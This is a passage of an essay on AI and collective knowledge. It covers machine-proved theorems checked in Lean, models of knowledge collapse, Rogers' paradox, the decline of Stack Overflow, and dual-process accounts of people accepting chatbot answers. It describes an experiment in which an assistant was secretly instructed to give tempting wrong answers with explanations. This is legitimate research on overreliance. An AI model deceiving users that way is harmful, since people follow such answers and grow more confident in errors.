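Computer scientists have long wanted to know when quantum computers can be dramatically faster than ordinary ones. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis connected part of this question to a conjecture about polynomials. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of its input, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm consults the input. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial has a low degree and varies appreciably across inputs, at least one bit has an appreciable influence on it. If this is true, an ordinary computer could estimate the probability by reading the most influential bit, putting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the remaining bits hardly mattered.

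Aaronson and Ambainis proved that if their conjecture is true, then for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, quantum computers have at most a polynomial advantage over classical computers in how often they must consult the input. Nobody could prove the conjecture itself. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) came with a complete version of the proof in Lean.

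The justification for the conclusion about quantum computers therefore has two necessary parts. People proved in 2009 that the conclusion follows from the conjecture, and a machine proved the conjecture 17 years later. Philosophers of group knowledge usually imagine this kind of division between colleagues, such as Hardwig's physicists. Here one contributor was a machine, and people had to study its proof before they could explain it.

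Experts began studying the proof at once. *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Jim Halverson rechecked the proof and Phiala Shanahan examined its formal version in Lean. Li-Yang Tan and three colleagues, who had earlier proved a special case, were studying the proof and preparing a shorter account. Until experts follow the whole argument, the justification for the machine's half rests mainly on Lean and on whoever has checked the formal statement. Experts who follow it gain their own reasons for believing the theorem and can defend it without mentioning Lean.

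Human understanding is not always the safer of the two supports, because readers can miss mistakes that a formal check would catch. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, which he blogged about in 2019, turned out to be fallacious. An author who tried to write that argument out in Lean would have got stuck at the mistake. On the other hand, Lean cannot detect that it has been given the wrong statement, as in the case of the twin primes, but an expert who follows the whole argument would probably notice. Since readers and checkers tend to miss different mistakes, a theorem that passes both is better supported than one that passes either alone.

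### The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a proof that most experts were wrong

Finding out whether a logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables can be made true could take about 10<sup>15</sup> attempts if you try every combination. Cleverer methods exist, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps any method needs for the hardest formulas still grows exponentially with the number of variables. When OpenAI published the local smoothing proof, it also announced a proof that this hypothesis is false. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the refutation has a Lean version and that researchers had generally thought the hypothesis true. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that problems in fields such as databases and computational biology are hard to solve, and those arguments have now lost a premise.

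OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead the work of verifying, studying and explaining the result. Until people understand the refutation, the justification for believing it lies in the Lean check and in a careful comparison of the formal statement with the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, are among the people best placed to make that comparison. Researchers still have to work out how much faster particular tasks can become and find the algorithms that achieve it. Understanding the proof should give them a better idea of where to start than seeing only the certificate.

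Hila's claim that models only pass on justification does not fit this case. Most computer scientists believed the opposite of what the model proved, so it can hardly have been repeating a conclusion they had already justified. The model learned its methods from human mathematicians, but doctoral students do too, and we do not say that a student's teachers had already justified the theorem she proves.

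It is more accurate to credit the justification for a machine-checked proof to people, the model and the checker together than to people alone, since the model contributed the proof. A defender of Hila might say that the justification is human because people designed Lean and chose its axioms. Without their work, a certificate would be worth little. But Lean's designers give us reason to trust the proof of a theorem they have never heard of, just as people who make thermometers give us reason to trust a reading without knowing the temperature.

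This refutes one part of Hila's third step, but not his claim that models do not understand what they pass on. DuVall defends a version of that claim for groups. On one account, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. On another, a group can understand more than its members, but DuVall argues that a contributing member must recognise that it depends on the others, and that models cannot do this. He still regards models as powerful tools, and Moshkovitz used one in that way. If DuVall is right, a mathematical community can get justified beliefs from machines but must do the understanding itself. In his second step, Hila said that relying on others is reasonable because someone in the chain understands the grounds. The local smoothing proof suggests that a sufficiently good check can make such reliance reasonable without that person, at least for a while.

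### Where no program can check the answer

Few questions outside mathematics have a checker like Lean. Software tests come close, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A laboratory can test a model's prediction that a new alloy will withstand a certain load, and the outcome doesn't depend on how plausible the prediction sounded. In such fields a model can also produce a result that becomes justified, but only once the experiment has been done, and the experiment may be expensive.

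Some questions have answers that no program can check. Suppose a historian asks a model why a small bank failed in 1893, and the model proposes an explanation nobody has suggested before, that the manager had lent too much to his brother-in-law's mill. She can check the ledger for the loans, but she can't run a program to determine whether they caused the failure or whether the bank would have collapsed anyway in that year's panic. If an earlier historian had established the explanation, the model could have passed on his justification. Because the explanation is new, the model has no justification to pass on, and its record on questions with known answers is weak evidence that it is right about one nobody has answered.

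Testimony theorists' demand that a person vouch for the output is much more reasonable here than for a theorem in Lean. Someone has to weigh the loans against the panic as causes of the bank's failure, consider other explanations, and be prepared to defend the conclusion to other historians. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. At a similar rate, a model could propose an explanation for every bank that failed in 1893 long before historians had properly examined the first few.

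## Bounded rationality: how sensible individual reliance can reduce shared knowledge

A travel agent asks a language model whether a client needs a visa to change planes in Istanbul. She could check the answer on a government website, but she has forty other messages to deal with. Simon's account of bounded rationality suggests that at some point she will treat the model's answer as good enough. If she considers only the consequences for herself, she can work out that point with simple arithmetic.

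### When checking stops paying

Let *r* be the chance that the model is right, *d* the chance that a check catches a wrong answer, *L* the agent's loss from passing on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose a wrong answer costs the agent £100 in refunds, a check takes £2 worth of her time, and checks catch 80 percent of errors. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, a check saves her £4 on average, so she checks. If it is right 98 percent of the time, a check saves only £1.60, so she stops checking. The last row of the table assumes that each error also costs the client £300.

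| | 95% model, checked | 98% model, unchecked | 98% model, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Agent's cost per question | £3.00 | £2.00 | £2.40 |
| Cost to agent and client together | £6.00 | £8.00 | £3.60 |

The better model saves the agent £1 per question, but twice as many of her clients get wrong answers. If an error costs a client more than £100, clients lose more than she gains. The agent and her clients would do best overall if she checked the better model too, but that would cost her 40p more per question than not checking. She stops checking once the model's accuracy passes 97.5 percent, and her clients then get fewer wrong answers than they did with the 95 percent model only if accuracy passes 99 percent.

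As Hila expected, the agent checks less when the model improves, despite being diligent and adding up her own costs correctly. In practice she also has to estimate *r* from experience. With the 95 percent model, each check has a 4 percent chance of exposing an error, so there is a 29 percent chance that 30 checks in a row will find nothing. An agent who stops after a run like that could easily be stopping too soon. Checking would also save her less if she knew less about visas. If she caught only 40 percent of errors, a check on the 95 percent model would save her, on average, exactly the £2 it costs.

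### Learning that also benefits other people

When the agent does check, she sometimes discovers that a rule has changed and tells her colleagues. They benefit, although she didn't consider their benefit when deciding whether to check. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model around this kind of benefit, which they call a learning externality.

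Their model divides knowledge into general and context-specific knowledge. In a valley of apple growers, for example, each grower needs general knowledge about which diseases are spreading and how to treat them, and context-specific knowledge about the state of his own trees. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when he has the other. A grower who knows which of his leaves have spots can do little about them if he doesn't know what causes them.

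A grower who inspects his trees learns about their condition, which helps his harvest, and about the disease itself. He reports what he learns about the disease to the growers' association, and everyone can use it next season. But his report is such a small part of what the association knows that he ignores it when he decides how long to spend inspecting.

Suppose an app tells each grower the condition of his trees. In the basic version of the model, the app adds nothing to general knowledge. It substitutes for inspection, because a grower who already knows the condition of his trees gains less by inspecting them. General knowledge, by contrast, makes inspection more worthwhile.

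Acemoglu and colleagues measure each kind of knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of what remains uncertain. A grower estimates one number for the diseases and another for his own trees, and each estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. With precision *p*, the chance of success is *G*(*p*) = 2Φ(√*p*) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This chance is 68 percent at a precision of 1 and 95 percent at a precision of 4.

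A grower's payoff, apart from a constant, is

*U* = Δ<sub>G</sub> *G*(*X*) + Δ<sub>X</sub> *G*(*X*) *G*(*Y*) − *e*<sup>α</sup>/α

The precision of what he knows about his own trees is

*Y* = 1/σ² + λ<sub>I</sub> *e* + τ<sub>A</sub>

and general knowledge changes from one season to the next according to

1/*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub> *I* *e*<sub>t</sub>) + Σ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
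|---|---|
| *X* | Precision of general knowledge (*X*<sub>t</sub> is its value in season *t*) |
| *Y* | Precision of the grower's knowledge of his own trees |
| *e* | Effort he puts into inspecting (*e*<sub>t</sub> in season *t*) |
| τ<sub>A</sub> | Precision of the AI advice |
| σ² | Variance in the state of trees from one grower to another, so that 1/σ² is the precision he has before he looks |
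| Σ² | Variance of the change in diseases between seasons |
| λ<sub>I</sub>, λ<sub>G</sub> | What a unit of effort adds to knowledge of his own trees, and to general knowledge |
| *I* | Size of the group that pools what it learns |
| Δ<sub>G</sub> | Value of being right about the diseases alone |
| Δ<sub>X</sub> | Extra value of being right about both (Δ<sub>G</sub> + Δ<sub>X</sub> = 1) |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |

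The payoff has no term for being right about one's own trees alone, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that this is worth nothing without general knowledge. A grower keeps inspecting until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

Δ<sub>X</sub> λ<sub>I</sub> *G*(*X*) *g*(*Y*) = *e*<sup>α−1</sup>

Here *g* is the slope of *G*, or how much a little more precision improves the chance of success. More general knowledge raises *G*(*X*), so the grower puts in more effort. Better AI advice raises *Y*, which lowers *g*, so he puts in less effort.

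### When shared knowledge collapses

General knowledge goes out of date because diseases change. Suppose *X* is 1 and Σ² is 0.25. If the growers contribute nothing, *X* falls to 0.8 by the next season and to 0.25 after twelve seasons. To keep it at 1, they have to add a third of a unit every season. A steady state is a level of general knowledge that growers maintain this way.

Zero general knowledge is always a steady state, since inspection is pointless if nobody knows anything about diseases. Whether a valley with a little general knowledge drifts towards zero or away from it depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1). This is the percentage by which growers cut their effort when the return to effort falls by 1 percent.

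When *X* is already small, halving it cuts the contributions needed to maintain it to about a quarter. It also reduces the growers' chance of being right about the diseases, and with it the return to effort, by about 30 percent. Knowledge then recovers if the elasticity ε is below 4 and keeps falling if ε is above 4. If ε is 2, for example, the growers halve their effort, which is a smaller drop than the drop in the contributions needed. If ε is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is a larger drop.

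Below 4, a valley that starts with any general knowledge ends up at the same positive steady state. Better AI advice lowers that level but does not create a trap. Above 4, there can be three steady states: zero, a high level, and an unstable level between them. A valley that starts above the unstable level climbs to the high one, while a valley that starts below it eventually loses all its general knowledge. As the advice gets more accurate, the high level falls and the unstable level rises until they meet at a threshold of accuracy, beyond which zero is the only steady state. A small improvement to the app that crosses this threshold can push a valley with plenty of general knowledge into a decline that ends with none, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Just short of the threshold, better advice also leaves growers knowing less about their own trees, because they inspect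 them so much less.

### Why welfare can peak below full accuracy

For any given level of general knowledge, a grower does better with a more accurate app. The harm comes when later growers inherit less general knowledge. The table shows the long-run results for an example with an elasticity of only 1, where α is 2, Σ² is 0.25, Δ<sub>G</sub> is 0 and all the other parameters are 1. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

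| Precision of AI advice | Chance of being right about the diseases | Chance of being right about his own trees | Payoff after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 71% | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 79% | 0.414 |
| 1 | 48% | 85% | 0.406 |
| 4 | 28% | 97% | 0.269 |

At first the app helps more than it harms. But a grower who is already right about his trees 85 percent of the time has little left to gain from better advice, while the loss of general knowledge does more and more harm. With a precision of 4, he almost always knows what state his trees are in but usually doesn't know what to do about it. Under a mild condition on σ², Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak at some finite accuracy, which may be zero. As accuracy grows without limit, welfare tends to zero, even when effort is too inelastic to create a trap.

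Better pooling of what people learn always helps. If two valleys merge their associations, the same inspections give each grower twice as much new information about diseases, which makes inspecting more worthwhile. Pooling also raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, but only slowly. In a very large group, that threshold grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so each tenfold increase in size raises it by the same amount. The best accuracy for such a group is 1/α of the threshold. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than four-fifths of the threshold. Holding accuracy at that level, one of the policies Acemoglu and colleagues consider, would therefore leave little room for error.

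AI could also improve pooling, for example by summarising every grower's reports. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge still tends to zero as advice becomes more accurate, as long as pooling does not improve too quickly.

### General knowledge from other sources

AI can also discover things that nobody knew. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension on synthetic data, in which AI systems add an amount τ<sub>syn</sub> to general knowledge every season:

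1/*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub> *I* *e*<sub>t</sub> + τ<sub>syn</sub>) + Σ²

Zero general knowledge is then no longer a steady state. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and general knowledge, but it cannot eliminate them. Even a small inflow makes a big difference, because a low level of knowledge takes little to maintain. In the valley from the last table, growers without the app add about 0.124 to general knowledge each season. If AI systems added 0.02, about a sixth as much, growers would still be right about the diseases 40 percent of the time after everyone stopped inspecting.

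Acemoglu and colleagues expect such inflows mainly where a program can check the results, as with formal proofs. The theorems that AI systems proved later in 2026 are a clear example.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this matters more than the extension allows. They point to AlphaFold, the AI system whose predicted protein structures biologists everywhere can use. In the extension, the inflow stays fixed as advice becomes more accurate. Kallel and El Louadi instead let the AI's contribution depend on its accuracy, so general knowledge can grow as advice improves. AI can also help a person share more of what she learns, for instance by turning a programmer's one-off repair into instructions for others. In the growers' model, that would raise λ<sub>G</sub>. I find this the most serious objection to the theory's pessimism, although it is stronger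 for mathematics and protein structures than for visa rules.

Another source of general knowledge is people whose main job is to preserve it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues populate their model with identical cohorts, each of which works for one period and is then replaced, so the model has no old people and no teachers. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers helped humans evolve long lives by feeding and raising children who were not their own. Robbins thinks experienced practitioners do something similar for knowledge. A retired grower who trains apprentices isn't trying to learn about his own trees, so the app doesn't take away his reason to teach. Robbins points out that the grower's contribution would enter the equations just as synthetic data does, and would remove the zero steady state.

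That is mathematically correct, but today's beginners are the growers who will retire in thirty years. If the app keeps them from learning much, they will have little to teach. Robbins's objection works best where an institution requires beginners to learn instead of leaving it to the market, as medical schools do.

### How much people cut their effort

Kallel and El Louadi call the elasticity of effort the "unmeasured linchpin" of the theory. With an elasticity above 4, people would cut their effort by more than a third if the return to effort fell by 10 percent. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers would react so strongly, since licences, liability and reputation give them other reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that required years of medical training make effort less elastic. Effort could be much more elastic for someone fixing his own spreadsheet,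 because nobody will ask him how he did it.

The criticism applies more to sudden collapse than to gradual decline. In the table of payoffs, growers with the most accurate app are a third worse off than growers with none, even though effort has an elasticity of only 1. Effort that did not depend on its private return would protect them. For example, if a professional body required every grower to inspect for a fixed number of hours, general knowledge would stay above a minimum level however good the app became.

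Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the response from firms that introduce AI assistants at different times, by comparing how much their staff then contribute to shared repositories and documentation. They admit that this would not give the elasticity in the theory, because people can keep learning while they share less. They also propose testing the theory by checking whether the quality of AI recommendations eventually falls in fields where people have stopped contributing. But in the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of AI advice, τ<sub>A</sub>, is a fixed number that doesn't depend on *X*. Advice that stayed accurate would therefore count against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the feedback loop but not the original.

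### Rogers' paradox

In 1988, Alan Rogers described a puzzle about copying. Suppose the best way to catch fish changes from time to time. Some people experiment, which takes time and effort but gives the right answer. Others copy, which takes neither but sometimes gives them a method that no longer works. Copying spreads while most people experiment, because there is plenty of good knowledge to copy. It stops spreading when copiers do no better than experimenters, and the population as a whole is then no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

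*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies this to language models. Some people find facts out for themselves and the others ask a model, which learns from what both groups write. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3, so people who find out get 0.7. People who ask get a payoff equal to the model's accuracy. While accuracy is above 0.7, more people switch to asking, less new information reaches the next model, and accuracy falls. If accuracy drops below 0.7, people switch back. Accuracy therefore settles at 0.7, and everyone gets the same payoff they would have got without the model.

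The number of people who must keep finding out facts for themselves depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose 5 percent of facts change between one model and the next. To keep accuracy at 70 percent, the share *h* who find out must satisfy 0.7 = 0.95 × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7], which gives about 12 percent. This assumes that models copy text perfectly and write none of the next model's training text themselves. If models wrote 30 percent of that text, the share would have to be about 18 percent.

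Hila thought a decline in knowledge might correct itself, and the two theories disagree about whether it would. In Le's theory, people return to learning when the model gets worse, which stops the decline, but only after the early gains are lost. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, a decline in general knowledge makes learning less rewarding, so people learn even less. Someone whose chatbot gives bad visa advice can look up the rule, as Le assumes, but a grower in a valley where nobody understands the disease any more can't restore that understanding by examining his own trees.

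The paradox is also weaker if people differ in how much it costs them to find out the answer. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and models writing 30 percent of the text, Le finds that the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and the people with the highest costs are the ones who gain. A low cost of checking also weakens the paradox. Suppose a check costs 0.05 and always exposes an error, and finding the right answer then costs the user another 0.3. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error, multiplied by the 0.7 she gains from correcting it, exceeds 0.05. This is the travel agent's rule with *d* equal to 1, *L* equal to 0.7 and *c* equal to 0.05. Accuracy settles at about 93 percent, where checking stops being worthwhile, and the average payoff settles at about 0.93.

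Le tested part of this theory on small language models. He invented 2,000 people, each with a home city, and trained a series of models, each partly on text its predecessor had written. In one set of runs, each model started from the previous model's weights, 30 percent of the text was fresh, and 40 percent of the people moved between one model and the next. The models then gave an outdated city for 21 percent of people, compared with at most 3 percent when all the text was fresh. The experiment shows that copying can preserve facts that are no longer true. Le has not tested the part of the theory about how people would respond. A current model that searches the web can avoid many outdated answers, provided somebody has discovered and published the new fact.

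### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, is the most popular test case for these theories. When programmers got help there with their own code, the answers stayed online for anyone to find. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database.

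| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT, which many programmers blame on the closing of beginners' questions. But if it had kept shrinking at its average pace from 2014 to 2022, it would have received about 80,000 questions in September 2026. The decline may also have reinforced itself, since people have less reason to ask questions when few are left to answer them.

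Researchers have tried several ways to isolate the effect of AI. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with other websites and estimated a 25 percent fall in activity, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) projected the earlier trend forward for 30 programming languages, using more than two million questions. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80 percent below the projection. This method also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed the trend after November 2022.

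Han and colleagues also examined which questions had disappeared by having an AI system grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 Python questions, after testing it on questions that four people had graded identically. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total to 7 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in basic questions occurred mainly in popular subjects, where models had the most text to learn from. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If the total fell from 100 questions to 20, for example, a rise from 15 to 54 percent would mean a drop from 15 advanced questions to about 11.

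The archive often already answers easy questions about popular subjects, so other readers may lose little when nobody posts one, though the person who would have asked may lose more. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Du and colleagues on seven related question-and-answer communities. In those where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while committed regulars hardly changed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) likewise cites research that found the decline mostly among newer users.

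However, The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that the most respected ones were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. This disagreement matters for Robbins's argument because experts can keep up the supply of knowledge for some years if only beginners leave, but the loss comes sooner if experts are leaving too.

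Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities, provides evidence on the other side. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 devoted to hobbies such as knitting. They used data from six months before ChatGPT's release and the same calendar months a year later. Posts to the advice communities rose by 5 percent relative to posts to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

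They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at that rate for years. These results are a good reason to be cautious about early estimates for Stack Overflow, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI contributed to a fall of 99 percent in under four years. The main Reddit comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. Posts to the advice communities were 24 percent higher in 2024 and 2025, but Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because by then Google had begun paying to use Reddit's content and showing AI summaries in its search results.

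Even a perfect measure of AI's effect on Stack Overflow would not show how much programmers know. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company executive who says people mistake a change in how programmers get knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi similarly say that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. But an answer in a private chat helps only the person who asked. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their AI assistants the same question and get five slightly different answers. The growers' association would have the same problem if its members kept learning but stopped sending in reports.

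The Stack Overflow counts also cannot be used to estimate the elasticity of effort, because the site does not record how much AI reduced the return to learning or how much less people learned as a result. A programmer who used to post a question and wait for an answer may now spend that hour on a harder problem, and what she learns may or may not reach anyone else.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers and editors have reacted differently. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews studies that compared articles similar to ChatGPT's answers with dissimilar articles, before and after ChatGPT's release. Views of the similar articles often fell, though the review says only that the results "loosely suggest" a decrease. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) studies how Google's AI summaries affect visits to Wikipedia and contrasts its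 results with another study's finding that activity rose on Reddit. Losing readers doesn't remove anything from Wikipedia, but some of those readers might have become editors.

The evidence on editing is less worrying for now. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing as muted and the effects on readership as varying by topic. It also cites estimates that a growing share of the text in new articles comes from AI. An editor who checks such text against its sources adds knowledge, as Le's checkers do, but edit counts don't distinguish this from pasting the text in unread, which adds only a copy.

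## Dual-process theory: when people accept answers without thinking them through

The travel agent stopped checking because it was no longer worth the effort. Other people accept a model's answers without considering whether to check them, as an editor may do when pasting AI-written text into an encyclopedia unread. Dual-process theory tries to explain what makes people stop and think, and some psychologists believe that AI answers can keep them from doing so.

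### What makes people stop and think

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses this puzzle to discuss the most common kind of dual-process theory, the default-interventionist model. In this model, System 1 proposes an answer, and System 2 steps in only if it detects a conflict between that answer and more careful reasoning. People who say 10 cents stop thinking at that point because thinking takes effort and they already have an answer.

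De Neys sees a paradox in this. To discover that a hunch conflicts with the result of careful reasoning, a person must already have done the reasoning. He traces the paradox to an assumption he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce answers like 5 cents. Experiments give this assumption little support. In one design, people give the first answer that comes to mind, often under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and then take as long as they like to give a second answer. Those whose second answer is correct usually gave the correct answer the first time. In one of the largest studies of such problems, limiting people's chance to deliberate lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. Even people who fall for the trap tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a version without one, so they may have partly noticed it.

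De Neys therefore places the conflict within System 1. He thinks that schooling and practice turn answers people once had to work out into intuitions, so an adult may feel drawn to both 10 cents and 5 cents. If the two intuitions have strengths *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, her uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*<sub>1</sub> − *I*<sub>2</sub>|

She starts to deliberate when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when *U* falls back below it. If she has only one intuition, *U* is 1 minus its strength, and if she has none, *U* is 1. De Neys expects the formula to need refining because it treats two weak intuitions the same as two strong ones.

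The formula suggests how chatbots might affect deliberation, though he does not discuss them. Suppose a chatbot's answer adds strength to whichever intuition it agrees with, and the threshold is 0.6. The strengths in the table are invented.

| Situation | Strength of intuitions | *U* | Does she deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She solves the bat-and-ball puzzle alone | 10 cents: 0.7; 5 cents: 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
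| The chatbot answers 10 cents | 10 cents: 0.95; 5 cents: 0.5 | 0.55 | No |
| The chatbot answers 5 cents | 10 cents: 0.7; 5 cents: 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| She faces a question on which she has no hunch | None | 1 | Yes |
| The chatbot answers that question | The chatbot's answer: 0.9 | 0.1 | No |

A wrong answer can therefore pass unnoticed if it matches a user's first thought, and the chatbot removes most doubt on subjects she knows nothing about. The chatbot is most likely to make her think when it contradicts something she firmly believes. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this prediction. Their models were better at arguing for true answers than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Less confident participants were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as a true one.

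The way an answer is written may also affect whether people think it through. Many psychologists think people deliberate when an answer comes to mind less fluently than usual. De Neys objects that this doesn't explain why one answer feels less fluent than another. His objection is weaker for text on a screen, because the text's fluency is a cue from outside the reader's mind. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that users may take a model's displayed step-by-step reasoning as a sign of genuine deliberation.

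The number of arguments can also mislead people, and a chatbot can produce many weak arguments as easily as a few. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Petty, Wegener and Briñol describe research in which nine weak arguments were more persuasive than three to people who were paying little attention. People who thought hard found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three, because nine gave them more to object to.

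### System 0 and System 3

Dual-process theory deals with what happens inside a person's head. Chiriatti and colleagues (2024) proposed the name System 0 for AI that processes information before a person thinks about it. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to summarise 300 reviews of a hotel. The summary mentions a noisy lift and a good breakfast but leaves out complaints about damp from 40 guests. However carefully she thinks about the lift and the breakfast, she won't learn about the damp that way.

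Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, automated reasoning outside the brain that people can call on at any point. (Earlier psychologists used the same label for a supposed monitor inside the mind that chooses between the other two systems.) Shaw and Nave describe several routes from a question to a response. The table applies three of them to a tenant who wants to know how much notice her landlord must give.

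| Route | What the person does | The tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Keeps reasoning and uses the AI for part of the work | Asks for the relevant law, compares it with her lease and reaches her own conclusion |
| Cognitive surrender | Gives the question a moment's thought, then adopts the AI's answer without verifying it | Has a vague idea, reads "two months" and repeats it |
| Autopilot | Passes on the AI's output without engaging with the question | Sends the reply her email program has drafted, without reading it |

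They also allow for mixed routes, such as accepting an answer and checking it afterwards. In their account, surrender is most likely when time is short, the task is complex, or the person knows little about the subject or trusts AI highly. They think people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, which weakens the doubt that would normally prompt deliberation.

### Seven puzzles and an assistant with planted errors

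Shaw and Nave tested this theory with 1,372 people, who answered 9,593 questions in total. Each person typed answers to seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Next to each puzzle, most participants had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, and a short explanation for it. Participants could ignore the assistant or reject its answers.

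In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong. These two figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

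They were also more confident. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than that of people working alone, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident. Jones and colleagues found a larger effect on the question their participants had felt least sure of. After participants discussed it with a model, their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

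Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, giving some 30 seconds per puzzle and the others no limit. Everyone had the assistant for six puzzles and worked alone on one as a baseline. Study 3 used the same setup with 450 people, but instead of setting a time limit, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

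| Share of puzzles solved | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, no time limit* | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds* | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*In Study 2, the last two columns cover only the 315 people who used the assistant at least twice.

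Everyone did worse under time pressure, partly because an unfinished puzzle counted as wrong. Time pressure did not make people open the assistant more often, and there was no clear sign that it made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. But frequent users with 30 seconds and correct advice did much better than people with unlimited time and no advice.

Payment and feedback made people more selective. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. Shaw and Nave describe this as reduced surrender. By another measure, the assistant's errors did at least as much harm as in the control group. Compared with working alone, getting wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 in the group with payment and feedback. People who had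 a reason to concentrate solved many more puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. These comparisons are rough because each person worked alone on only one puzzle.

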